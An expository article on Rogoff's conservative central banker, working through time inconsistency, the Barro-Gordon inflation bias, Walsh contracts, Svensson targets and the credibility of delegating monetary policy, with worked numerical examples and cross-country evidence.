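# Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker: Delegation as a Means of Commitment

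## Why a well-meaning central bank can produce too much inflation

A conservative central banker is one who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that a society can do better by its own standards if it hands monetary policy, the control of interest rates and the money supply, to such a person. He was addressing a problem that other economists had set out over the preceding decade. A central bank that shares the public's aims exactly, understands the economy and makes no mistakes can still produce more inflation than anybody wants, without raising employment.

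Barro (1984) recounts in *Rules versus Discretion* that older arguments for tying a central bank to a rule were based on policymakers' imperfect knowledge of the economy and the influence of special interests. These arguments gave no obvious reason to constrain a policymaker who was both clever and benevolent.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977) supplied that case in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They studied what economists now call time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

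One of their examples concerns a flood plain. Suppose that society would be better off with no houses there, but that once houses exist, the best course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no defences. If people believed this, they would settle elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are built, the same government, with the same aims, will prefer to protect them. So they build on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. A law against building houses there would have prevented this.

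The government has the same aims as its citizens and is not short-sighted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004) stressed these shared aims and the absence of any unforeseen shock in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, its account of the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics. The problem arises because people act on a forecast of policy before the government chooses it. A government that takes each decision on its merits therefore ignores how the expectation of its policy affected what people had already done. Kydland and Prescott showed that this omission is harmless only if later policy has no influence on earlier private decisions, or if a change in those decisions would not affect welfare.

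Under discretion, a central bank chooses policy afresh in each period, when people's expectations are already fixed. Under commitment, it binds itself in advance to a policy, which may depend on later shocks.

### Wages first, inflation second

Kydland and Prescott sketched a monetary example, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed it into a theory of why inflation runs high. Firms and workers agree on money wages for the coming year, allowing for the inflation they expect, and the central bank then sets policy. If the bank lets prices rise faster than the wage bargain allowed for, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The bank would welcome the extra employment, so it has a reason to inflate. The wage setters know this and ask for higher wages at the outset. Low inflation would then leave labour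 too expensive and put people out of work, so the policymaker, in Barro's phrase, "must choose a high rate of inflation just to stay even".

The argument assumes that the bank wants more employment than the economy produces by itself. Barro and Gordon explain this by pointing to taxes and unemployment compensation, which discourage work. Someone deciding whether to work another hour compares the effort with the wage after tax, but the hour is worth the full wage to society, so people work less than would be best for everyone. The government cannot just remove the distortion, because it has to finance its spending and any practical tax discourages something. Without a distortion of this kind, the bank would have no reason to create surprise inflation, and the problem would not arise.

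A central bank may be tempted to create surprise inflation to reduce the real value of government debt, as well as to raise employment. Such inflation works like a tax that nobody had the chance to avoid. Barro and Gordon, in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), put the public debt of the United States in 1981 at about $1 trillion, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. That was roughly what the government earned from creating money in a year. The rest of this analysis considers only employment, but a bank with no interest in employment could face the same problem because of the debt.

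### The model

Let y be employment relative to its natural level, meaning the level that results when wage setters forecast inflation correctly and no shock occurs. Then

y = π − πe + s

where π is inflation, πe is expected inflation and s is a supply shock: an unexpected change in production conditions, such as a jump in oil prices, that forces a choice between stable inflation and stable employment. The shock has mean 0 and variance σ², and bad news is a negative s. Wage setters form πe before the shock arrives. The bank picks π afterwards, having seen it.

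Society's loss is

L = ½[(y − k)² + π²]

where k is the shortfall of natural employment from the desired level, the gap that taxes and other distortions create. The squares make large misses disproportionately costly. The bank minimises this same loss; there is no divergence between its aims and the public's. The π² term is the softest part of the construction, since Barro and Gordon themselves concede that economists have no convincing account of why inflation is very costly.

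Under discretion the bank takes πe as a given number. It chooses π to minimise ½[(π − πe + s − k)² + π²]. A small increase in π changes this loss at the rate (π − πe + s − k) + π, and at the best choice the rate is zero, so

π = ½(πe + k − s).

The wage setters can work this out as well as the bank can. They cannot foresee s, but they know that it averages zero, so a correct forecast has to satisfy πe = ½(πe + k). The only solution is πe = k. Putting this back into the bank's formula gives

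π = k − s/2 and y = s/2.

Under discretion, average inflation is k rather than the socially best rate of zero, but average employment is the same at either rate. This excess inflation is called the inflation bias.

An example with k = 1 and no shock shows why expectations settle there and no lower. If wage setters expected zero inflation, the bank would choose ½. If they expected ½, it would choose ¾, and if they expected ¾, it would choose ⅞. The bank stops choosing more inflation than wage setters expect only when they expect 1, because at that rate further inflation would do enough harm to offset the benefit of more employment. The bias also grows with k. Barro and Gordon similarly predicted from their own version of the model that a lasting rise in the natural rate of unemployment would bring a lasting rise in inflation.

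Now suppose that the bank could bind itself, before the wage bargain, to a formula of the form π = a − bs. Wage setters would expect a. The constant therefore drops out of the employment equation and does nothing except add to the cost of inflation, so the best a is zero. The choice of b decides how to divide a shock between inflation and employment. With employment at (1 − b)s and inflation at −bs, the loss from shocks is ½[(1 − b)² + b²]σ², which is smallest at b = ½. The best commitment is then

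π = −s/2, again with y = s/2.

Commitment removes only the inflation bias, so the bank responds to shocks exactly as it does under discretion. With k still equal to 1, an oil shock of s = −1 lowers employment by ½ under both arrangements, and inflation goes to ½ under commitment and to 1½ under discretion.

The best policy is also time-inconsistent. Once wage setters trust the formula and set πe = 0, the bank's best choice is ½(k − s), which is k/2 higher than the promised −s/2. Without a way to commit, announcing the best policy is no more credible than the announcement about the levees.

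Barro and Gordon assume that the policymaker knows no more than the public when it sets inflation, and they conclude that under commitment it would stop trying to counter recessions altogether. In this model, by contrast, the bank sees the shock after wages are set, so it can do some good by reacting, and a commitment that prevented it from reacting would lose that benefit.

### What a rigid rule costs

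That drawback appears if the bank must deliver zero inflation whatever happens. Expected inflation is then zero, but every shock affects employment in full, so y = s. The expected losses under the three arrangements are as follows.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | k = 1, σ = 1 | k = 1, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discretion | k² + σ²/4 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Best commitment | k²/2 + σ²/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
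| Rigid zero inflation | k²/2 + σ²/2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Every entry includes a loss of k²/2, or 0.5 here, from the employment gap itself, which no monetary arrangement can remove. Discretion adds another 0.5 for average inflation. The rigid rule avoids this extra loss but doubles the loss from shocks, from 0.25 to 0.5 in the calmer economy (σ = 1) and from 1 to 2 in the more turbulent one (σ = 2). The total loss is therefore smaller under the rigid rule than under discretion when σ = 1, and larger when σ = 2. The two losses are equal when σ² = 2k².

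The best commitment outperforms the other two in both columns, but Barro gives a practical reason to consider them. A rule with contingencies is hard to verify, because outsiders can easily confuse a permitted response to an emergency with cheating, and a policymaker who has let inflation rise will be inclined to blame an emergency. He therefore favoured simple rules, with exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars. The difficulty is acute in the model, where wage setters must check the bank's conduct against the formula π = −s/2 even though they may be unable to measure the shock s. The 0.75 is better read as a benchmark than as the result of a policy that a legislature could write down.

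### The bank as a player in Newcomb's problem

The bank's position closely resembles a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and that philosophers still argue over. A player faces an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Whatever the closed box now holds, taking both yields $1,000 more. Yet people who take both usually leave with only $1,000, while those who take just the closed box usually leave with $1 million. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken the closed box alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious,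 but that people split about evenly on what it is.

Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter connected the puzzle to government policy in 1982, with Kydland and Prescott's problem in view. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, went further and called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". (Expectations are rational, in the economists' sense, when people make the best forecast that their information allows.) The wage setters are the predictor. They have no special powers; they forecast the bank's choice by solving the bank's own problem, as in the derivation above. With k = 1 and no shock, society's losses are these:

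| Wage setters expect | Bank delivers zero inflation | Bank makes its best reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation of 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 (inflation of ½) |
| Inflation of 1 | 2 (a recession) | 1 (inflation of 1) |

The argument for inflating, which is hard to fault, compares the losses within each row. Wages are already set, so the bank can no longer change what inflation the wage setters expected. If they expected zero, some inflation cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.25. If they expected 1, inflation of 1 cuts the loss from 2 to 1. A bank that cares about the public should therefore inflate in either case, since holding back would do avoidable harm.

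But wage setters can follow this reasoning too. They expect inflation of 1, and the government ends up in the bottom right corner with a loss of 1. If wage setters know that the government will hold inflation to zero, it ends up in the top left corner with a loss of 0.5. The top right corner has the smallest loss, but Barro and Gordon call this outcome cheating, and only a bank that people systematically misjudge can reach it.

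Writers on decision theory disagree about whether the better result makes holding back the rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and AI, has proposed starting from the agents who leave with the most money and working out from them what counts as reasonable. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a reply to him, objects that outside rewards for a disposition need not make the acts it produces any more reasonable. On this view, the player who takes both boxes envies the other player's disposition, not the choice. She wishes she had that disposition, so that the predictor would put in the million, and could still take both boxes. Similarly, a central bank would like the public to expect low inflation and then to inflate anyway, which is the outcome in the top right corner.

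Monetary policy does not require settling the dispute over Newcomb's problem, because both sides agree that, before the forecast is made, it is better to be an agent from whom wage setters expect low inflation. Newcomb's player usually enters after the prediction has been made, but a government can act before anyone bargains over wages. It can accept every step of the argument for inflating and still arrange in advance for someone who weighs inflation differently to make the later choice.

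## Rogoff's proposal and the rival designs

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, concluded that the ideal central banker places more weight on stable inflation than society does, but not infinite weight. Such a banker lowers the inflation that wage setters expect, but lets employment vary too much when supply shocks are large.

### The banker's choice

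Society's loss gives inflation a weight of 1. Suppose that the government appoints someone who gives it 1 + δ, and who therefore minimises

½[(y − k)² + (1 + δ)π²].

The delegate wants as much employment as everyone else does, since k is the same, and makes no promises. After the appointment everything proceeds as under discretion. A small increase in π changes the banker's loss at the rate (π − πe + s − k) + (1 + δ)π. Setting this to zero gives

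π = (πe + k − s)/(2 + δ).

Wage setters know whom the government has appointed, so a correct forecast satisfies πe = (πe + k)/(2 + δ), which means that πe = k/(1 + δ). It follows that

π = k/(1 + δ) − s/(2 + δ) and y = s(1 + δ)/(2 + δ).

With δ = 0 this is ordinary discretion. As δ rises, average inflation falls towards zero and employment absorbs a larger share of each shock. That share is half at δ = 0, two thirds at δ = 1, and nearly all when δ is very large, where the banker in effect follows the rigid zero-inflation rule. Average employment stays at its natural level throughout, so in this model a conservative central banker makes unemployment more variable but not permanently higher.

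### Why the best weight is finite

Society judges the appointment by its own loss, which on average is

k²/2 + k²/[2(1 + δ)²] + (σ²/2)[1 + (1 + δ)²]/(2 + δ)².

The first term is the fixed loss from the employment gap, the second is the loss from average inflation, and the third is the loss from shocks.

With k = σ = 1 and a banker who shares society's weights (δ = 0), average inflation adds 0.5 to society's loss and shocks add 0.25. Raising δ to 0.1 lowers the loss from average inflation to 0.413 and raises the loss from shocks only to 0.2506. The loss from shocks barely changes because the bank was already dividing shocks between inflation and employment in the best way, and a small step away from the best choice does almost no harm. Average inflation was far too high, so even a small cut reduces the loss noticeably.

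The same reasoning applies starting from the rigid rule, under which average inflation causes no loss and shocks cause a loss of 0.5. Replacing the rule with a banker whose δ is 9 raises average inflation to 0.1, which causes a loss of 0.005, but reduces the loss from shocks to 0.417. The change helps because average inflation starts at its best value, while the response to shocks starts far from its best value. Some conservatism therefore always helps if there is an inflation bias, and total conservatism is always too much if there are shocks. Rogoff proved this with an envelope theorem, a general result about how little small changes matter near an optimum.

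The best δ balances the two effects. It satisfies

δ = (k²/σ²)[(2 + δ)/(1 + δ)]³.

The equation is awkward to solve because it is a quartic with δ on both sides, but Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling (1995) found a closed-form solution to Rogoff's version in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model*. Trial and error also gives numerical values quickly.

| | k = 1, σ = 1 | k = 1, σ = 2 |
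| --- | --- | --- |
| Best extra weight δ | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| Average inflation | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Share of a shock falling on employment | 76% | 65% |
| Expected loss with this banker | 0.867 | 1.735 |
| Expected loss under discretion | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss under the best commitment | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Appointing a conservative central banker achieves about three quarters of the gain from full commitment in the calmer economy and about half in the more turbulent one. In the calmer economy, an oil shock of s = −1 then lowers employment by 0.76 and brings inflation to 0.54. Under discretion, the same shock lowers employment by 0.5 and brings inflation to 1.5.

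Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, also find, in a more general version of the model, that the best banker is more conservative where natural unemployment is higher and less so where shocks are larger. Their model also lets the government keep some influence over policy. If the bank's own aims count for a fraction γ of the decision and society's for the rest, only the product of γ and δ matters. In the calmer economy, a government that keeps half the say should therefore appoint someone with a δ of about 4.5 instead of 2.24.

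Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative central banks*, used Rogoff's model to work out how conservative an actual central banker should be, and arrived at "almost twice what society would have chosen". If that ratio refers to the weight on inflation, δ is a little below 1, close to the right-hand column of the table. They also found that countries with persistently volatile output should choose a central banker who is more averse to inflation than society, but less averse than the one a stable developed economy should choose.

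Hughes Hallett, Libich and Stehlík (2007), in *Rogoff Revisited*, added to Rogoff's model a government that stimulates the economy by borrowing, and reported that a conservative banker may then raise average inflation. This happens only where there would otherwise have been deflation. In their solution, average inflation is proportional to the weight the banker gives output relative to inflation, so a more conservative banker always brings it closer to the target of zero. They also found that appointing a conservative banker can reverse the bank's response to a shock, but only if the public sees the shock as soon as the bank does, which Rogoff's model rules out.

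### A paper about targets

The main subject of Rogoff's 1985 paper was how a central bank could follow a rule closely enough to be believed and still have room to respond to shocks. Economists usually remember the paper for the conservative central banker, whom Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, calls "one illustrative example". The paper considered targets for inflation, nominal income (total income in money terms), the money supply and interest rates. The banker with extra weight δ is the inflation case, a bank with a target of zero and a finite penalty for missing it. The "degree of commitment" in the 1985 paper's title is the size of that penalty.

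The choice of target matters as well as the penalty. Suppose that output moves with employment, so that growth in nominal income is π + y, and that the bank must hold this at zero. Wage setters then expect no inflation, and a shock s produces π = −s/2 and y = s/2, which is exactly the best commitment. After a bad harvest, for example, prices rise and output falls, each by half the size of the shock. The match is exact only because society here gives inflation and employment equal weight and surprise inflation raises employment one for one, but it shows why a strict target for one quantity can do much less harm than a strict target for another.

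A money-supply target is like a nominal income target with an extra source of error. If the speed at which money circulates changes unexpectedly by v, holding the money supply fixed gives π + y = v, which adds a quarter of the variance of v to society's loss. If that variance exceeds 2k², the strict money rule is worse than discretion. Milton Friedman wanted to write a fixed rate of money growth into the United States constitution. Rogoff argues that this would have been a mistake because Friedman did not foresee how changes in payment systems would destabilise the demand for money.

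The paper first circulated at the International Monetary Fund in 1982. Rogoff's 1983 version, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, had the subtitle "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs", which describes the argument better than the final title. He recalls that it was hard to publish. Most research on credibility at the time relied on increasingly elaborate game theory, and referees doubted that an institution could help, since a government could take away the central bank's independence whenever convenient.

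### Paying for low inflation, or aiming below it

The conservative banker improves on discretion but never reaches full commitment, because the same parameter δ governs both average inflation and the response to shocks. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, separated them. His government appoints a banker who shares society's aims and attaches a penalty to inflation. In the present model the right penalty is kπ, so the banker minimises

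½[(y − k)² + π²] + kπ.

The best choice now satisfies (y − k) + π + k = 0. The two k's cancel, so wage setters expect zero inflation. Inflation is then π = −s/2, as under the best commitment, and the loss is 0.75 when σ = 1.

The penalty works because it is linear. Each extra point of inflation adds k to the penalty, whether inflation is already high or low, and this exactly offsets the banker's temptation to create more jobs. The penalty therefore lowers average inflation without changing how the banker splits the effect of a shock between inflation and employment. Under Rogoff's extra weight on inflation, the penalty for each extra point grows as inflation rises, so it discourages the banker most when a large shock makes some inflation desirable.

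Walsh's contract also addresses Barro's worry about rules with exceptions that outsiders cannot verify. Nobody has to measure s, because the government needs only the published inflation rate to apply the contract. The result holds even when the bank has private information about the economy. The penalty does not have to be money. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, suggest that it could be a lower chance of reappointment, or the loss of reputation that follows a critical public review. But the government must still know k. It must also know how much the banker minds the penalty compared with the harm to society, and this may vary from one governor to another.

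Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, obtained the same result without a contract. His banker has society's weights and a target that lies below the best inflation rate by the amount of the bias. With a best rate of zero, the target is −k and the banker minimises ½[(y − k)² + (π + k)²]. Expanding the second square gives

½(π + k)² = ½π² + kπ + ½k².

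This is Walsh's objective plus the constant k²/2, so the two bankers behave identically. Both do better than Rogoff's banker by society's standards.

Svensson thought that an inflation target would be much easier to introduce than a contract, but the target has to be set below the inflation rate the government wants. If the best rate is 2% and the bias is one percentage point, the government sets a target of 1%, and inflation averages 2%. The bank misses its target year after year, as everyone expects, even though the arrangement is working as intended. Svensson acknowledged that such targets may be exceeded on average and may lack full credibility. The government would also have to resist the obvious suggestion that it raise the target to 2%, because inflation would then be 3%.

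The evidence fits the view that independent central banks have a lower inflation target better than the view that they put more weight on stabilizing inflation. If they were conservative in Rogoff's sense, their countries should have steadier inflation and less steady output. Walsh (2005) reports in the survey *Central bank independence* that researchers found lower average inflation in developed countries with independent central banks, but no relationship between independence and swings in output. He points out that this is what one would expect if independent banks wanted a different inflation rate from their governments but cared just as much about missing it. This is weak evidence about which design is best, since few of the banks studied had been set up with either model in mind.

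### An escape clause

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 design kept Rogoff's conservative banker but let the government override the banker's decision by incurring a penalty. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts note that this penalty then measures the bank's independence.

Suppose that δ is 2.24, expected inflation is 0.31 and overriding the banker adds 0.5 to the government's loss, measured in the units of society's loss. If the government doesn't override after the shock, it loses the square of the gap between the inflation it would choose and the inflation the banker chooses. If the shock s is −1, the government would choose 1.16 and the banker chooses 0.54. An override would reduce the government's loss by about 0.37, which is less than the 0.5 it would add, so the banker's decision stands. If s is −3, the government would choose 2.16 and the banker, left alone, would choose 1.02. An override would then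 reduce the loss by about 1.3. The banker anticipates this and raises inflation to about 1.45, just enough to prevent an override. Large shocks therefore get a fuller response, and the government never has to use its power.

The clause weakens credibility somewhat. A favourable shock of the same size, s = 3, would not trigger an override, because the banker's inflation rate is then much closer to the government's. The threat of an override therefore raises inflation after bad shocks more often than it lowers inflation after good ones. Wage setters will anticipate this, so expected inflation must be somewhat above the 0.31 in the example. Lohmann's design still involves a compromise between credibility and flexibility, which Walsh and Svensson appeared to have made unnecessary.

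### When conservatism is still needed

Walsh's penalty and Svensson's target remove the bias completely if the government knows its size in advance. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997), in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, considered what happens when the bias varies. In their model, the supply shock is z + e. Wage setters see z before they sign contracts, and only the bank sees e in time to act on it. The bias under discretion is then k − z, so wage setters know that bad news about z makes the bank more eager to inflate.

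A contract that adjusted the penalty to each new value of z would still work perfectly. A contract with the penalty fixed at k would remove only the average bias, and inflation would still move up and down with z for no benefit. A conservative banker could supplement this contract, because a heavier weight on inflation would damp these movements. The best extra weight, δ, solves the equation given earlier, with the variance of z in place of k² and σ² now the variance of e. If z is equally likely to be ½ or −½ and e has a variance of 1, the best δ is 0.89. Adding it to the contract cuts the combined loss from shocks and fluctuating bias from 0.375 to 0.309.

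Persson and Tabellini reach a similar conclusion. They doubt that a contract could depend on the natural rate of output, because estimates of it differ between economic models and nobody can verify them. When the natural rate varies enough, their best contract combines the linear penalty with a penalty on squared deviations from an inflation target. The squared penalty grows with the variance of the natural rate and shrinks with the variance of supply shocks, just as δ does. Svensson also found that if unemployment in one year carries over into the next, even a target that changes with the state of the economy leaves inflation too variable. Giving that target to a banker who puts extra weight on inflation delivers the commitment outcome, though a linear contract whose penalty changes with the state of the economy does not have this problem.

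The problem can reverse near the lower limit on interest rates, where a central bank that has already cut its rate to zero would like people to expect more inflation, since that makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. Persson and Tabellini show that the best contract may then reward inflation instead of penalising it, and that the inflation target should be above the socially best inflation rate. In their illustrative calculation, the target is roughly 2.5% when the best rate is 2%. *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps*, by contrast, argues that Rogoff's banker can correct a bias towards deflation. Fear that interest rates will hit the limit in future keeps inflation below target even in normal times, and a banker who cares more about inflation also resists this shortfall.

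Rogoff credits Svensson and John Taylor with persuading many economists that the right rule would remove the trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Taylor's rule sets the interest rate by a formula based on inflation and output. Such rules had not allowed for the financial crisis of 2008, and Rogoff thinks that central banks were too slow to set them aside and that this made the recession deeper and longer. He now considers the interest rate built into Taylor's original formula too high, and its weight on output too low. But a rule that allows for such revisions also gives an opportunistic government an excuse to inflate.

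This argument is strongest against formulas like Taylor's. Walsh's contract does not prescribe a response to any shock, so a bank working under it could have reacted to the crisis as it saw fit. The contract's weakness is that somebody has to set the penalty rate in advance. If a crisis changes k or leaves the bank unable to raise inflation, that rate will be wrong when the bank's decisions matter most.

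## Whether delegation really commits a government

All of these designs work only if the government leaves the banker alone after wages are set. At that point the government would like more inflation than the banker is about to deliver, and it usually has some power over the banker's job. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that a contract with the central bank therefore only moves the motive to inflate from the bank to the government. Wage setters must then judge whether the government will resist that motive.

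The referees who doubted Rogoff's 1985 paper had the same worry. Rogoff recalls that they called an independent central bank "merely a superficial veil". In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, which he presented in December 1986, he agreed that this was a serious objection, but replied that governments cannot act immediately and that even a short delay may be enough.

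### What the government gains from an override

Suppose that the government can set inflation itself after expectations have formed. Its gain, as with Lohmann's escape clause, is the square of the gap between its preferred inflation rate and the banker's. With no shock, the banker delivers πe and the government would choose ½(πe + k), so the gain is (k − πe)²/4. The gain is larger when people expect less inflation. With k = σ = 1 the figures are these:

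| Supply shock | Gain from overriding the best conservative banker | Gain from overriding a banker on Walsh's contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s = 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| s = 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| s = −1 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| s = −2 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

In a year without a shock, Walsh's contract is about twice as tempting to break as Rogoff's appointment, because it brings expected inflation down to zero. But the temptation under Walsh's contract is the same every year, because Walsh's banker responds to shocks as the government would. The conservative banker does less for employment after a bad shock than the government would like, so their disagreement widens. When the shock s is below about −0.6, the government gains more from overriding the conservative banker than from breaking Walsh's contract.

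If the government can override the banker without penalty, it will do so even for a gain of 0.01. Wage setters foresee this and expect inflation of 1. The government then produces inflation of 1 on average, and society's loss returns to 1.25, its level without delegation.

If overriding the banker carried a fixed cost above 0.25, the government would never break Walsh's contract, and society would have the full benefit of commitment. But no fixed cost is high enough to protect the conservative banker from an override after every shock, because the government's gain from overriding grows without limit as shocks get worse. This is why Lohmann's banker gives way after large shocks.

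### Delay

Rogoff argued in 1986 that an independent central bank can be useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, provided that revocation takes time. In the model, the delay has to last only until the banker has set inflation for the year. Congress may sincerely complain throughout the year that interest rates are too high, because it no longer benefits from a conservative banker once wages are set. But when the banker's term ends, Congress gains by reappointing the same person, because the next wage bargain still lies ahead.

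Committee hearings and debates can delay a legislature that wants to override the central bank, but only if some members use them to stall. Rogoff pointed out that surprise inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so the creditors' representatives have a reason to do so. But his model gives everyone the same loss function, so all its citizens would want the override at the same moment. The model therefore cannot explain the delay on which delegation depends, and Rogoff conceded that a satisfactory theory would need further research.

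### Costs of changing the contract

McCallum had suggested that the government would not enforce the best contract. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, argued that it would not even sign it, since a government that wants to inflate would choose a penalty of zero. He then supposed that the government suffers a loss if it departs from the best contract, such as damage to its reputation in financial markets, and that this loss rises with the square of the departure.

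A cost of this form does not restore the best contract, because the first small cut in the penalty costs almost nothing and brings a real benefit. If h measures the government's aversion to changing the contract, Bilbiie's formula, applied to the present model, gives a penalty of

2hk/(1 + 2h)

instead of k. The two are equal only if h is infinite. With k = 1 and h = 1, the penalty is two thirds of the right size and average inflation is 0.33. With h = 10, average inflation is below 0.05. Infinite aversion is therefore necessary for a perfect result, but a large finite aversion removes nearly all of the inflation bias.

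Bilbiie also considered a government that dislikes changing the contract. Such a government cuts the penalty by the same proportion each year, and the penalty eventually disappears. With h = 10, the cut is about 5% a year, so the penalty halves in about 14 years. Bilbiie concludes that this kind of reluctance only postpones the problem, although most governments would not last that long.

His result also assumes that the government takes wage setters' forecast of the contract as given, even though it chooses the contract before they form that forecast. This is reasonable if wage setters cannot see the contract, or if they believe the government can rewrite it after the wage bargain. If they can see it and know it will stand for the year, a heavier penalty lowers expected inflation, so the government has a reason to choose one. The dispute between Bilbiie and Rogoff is therefore about whether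 the contract's terms can change faster than wages.

### Reputation

A government might also refrain from overriding the banker to protect its reputation. Suppose that after an override wage setters expect ordinary discretion for one year and then trust the arrangement again. Breaking Walsh's contract lowers the government's loss by 0.25 this year and raises it by 0.5 next year, so the government keeps the contract if it gives next year's losses at least half the weight of this year's. With the conservative banker and no shock, an override lowers the loss by 0.12 this year and raises it by 0.38 next year, so a weight of about a third is enough. After a shock of −2, an override lowers this year's loss by 0.76. One year of distrust would not deter the government then, and two years would deter it only if it hardly discounted the future.

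Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, used this kind of reasoning against McCallum. In their model the government bears a cost when it sacks and replaces its central banker. They found that delegation could then sustain zero inflation in economies with relatively high discount rates, where it would otherwise be impossible. With the numbers above, a dismissal cost of 0.1 reduces the government's gain from breaking Walsh's contract to 0.15, and it refrains even if it gives next year's losses a weight of only 0.3. Delegation does more than move the problem in this case, because the government would face no dismissal cost if it set policy itself.

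Reputation is fragile, however. Wage setters could just as rationally never trust the government, which would then have no reputation to protect. They also have to agree on what counts as a breach and how long to punish it. Rogoff thought that an institution might help them agree even if it had no binding force of its own, though he called this argument strained. He took more seriously the idea that every rule ultimately depends on reputation, including a constitution, which lasts because people expect that revoking it would lead to something worse. If so, no arrangement binds a government absolutely. A country can still discourage a breach by linking its monetary promise to other promises, so that breaking one puts the others in doubt.

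### Knowing what the banker wants

Even a central banker who cannot be dismissed lowers expected inflation only if wage setters know the banker's preferences. Matthew Canzoneri objected in 1985 that they can never be certain of those preferences. If a government announced that it had appointed a conservative, the public could not check directly.

Rogoff replied that the public need not be certain of a candidate's preferences. It can judge candidates by their careers, their friends and their past statements, as voters judge politicians. If the government can choose from a group whose members are more likely to be conservative, expected inflation falls even though some of them will turn out not to be. This answer seems right, but the benefit then depends on how reliable these signals are, and a candidate who wants the job has an obvious reason to say what the person making the appointment wants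 to hear.

### Whether the bank needs restraining at all

McCallum also objected to the assumption that a central bank without a binding commitment must produce too much inflation. A bank chooses its average inflation separately from its response to shocks, so it can keep the average low and still respond fully. In the model, a bank that aimed for natural employment, instead of a level k above it, would produce π = −s/2 and a loss of 0.75, lower than the 0.867 that Rogoff's best banker achieves.

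A bank that shares society's aims and takes each decision on its merits will choose to inflate. To resist, McCallum's bank must either look beyond the current year or not want the extra employment. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the U.S. Federal Reserve, supported the second possibility in a 1997 book, where he argued that policymakers do not try to push output above its natural level. Bilbiie finds the book convincing on this point.

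This is good evidence against the view that central bankers struggle every year with a temptation to create jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments, which may still want the extra employment. Governments may have solved the problem by appointing central bankers who do not share that aim. That would be delegation, though not the form Rogoff described, and McCallum's point about the override would apply to it too.

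A conservative banker may be useful even if nobody wants extra employment. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler showed in 1999 that commitment still brings gains when firms set prices based partly on the inflation they expect. If a shock to costs fades by half each year, and people expect the bank to respond in the same way to what remains of it next year, firms raise prices less today. A given loss of output then reduces inflation by nearly twice as much as it would with expectations fixed. A bank acting under discretion takes expectations as given, so it ignores about half of this reduction and does too little against inflation. A banker who gives output about half of society's weight corrects the error. Conservatism therefore improves the response to shocks in this model, although it worsens the response in Rogoff's. The advantage disappears if shocks do not last.

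### Independence and inflation across countries

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found the pattern that Walsh's survey describes, in which countries with more independent central banks have lower inflation but no less steady output. Inflation was also steadier in those countries, and growth was unaffected. A year later, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer agreed that independence appeared to have no drawbacks on the existing evidence, but looked for a hidden one.

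They found that, across industrialised countries since 1962, output losses during recessions were larger where the central bank was more independent. The relationship was statistically significant and held when they allowed for differences in labour markets. In the early 1980s, the United States lost output worth 16.2% of GDP while inflation fell by 8.8 percentage points, or 1.8% of GDP for each point. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was more independent and had a stronger reputation for resisting inflation, yet Germany lost 21.2% while inflation fell by 6 points, or 3.6% for each point.

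This is awkward for the theory of delegation. If German wage setters had believed the Bundesbank, they would have asked for smaller rises as soon as it tightened policy, and disinflation should have caused little loss of output. Debelle and Fischer suspected that the bank had much more credibility in financial markets than in labour markets. That would not be enough for Rogoff's mechanism, which depends on the expectations of the people who set wages.

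Their other evidence is mixed. Between 1960 and 1992 average growth was the same in the two countries, but Germany had steadier inflation and less steady growth, as Rogoff's model predicts for the country with the more conservative bank. Across the whole group, countries with more variable inflation also tended to have more variable growth, although this relationship was no longer statistically significant when Greece was excluded. Debelle and Fischer thought some countries had simply suffered larger shocks or had less capable policymakers.

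None of these correlations shows that independence caused low inflation. A public that strongly dislikes inflation may both demand an independent bank and elect governments that would avoid inflation anyway. In samples that included developing countries, legal independence was not associated with lower inflation, perhaps because the laws there were a poor guide to how independent the banks were in practice. Bilbiie adds that milder shocks and better economic understanding could explain much of the fall in inflation in rich countries.

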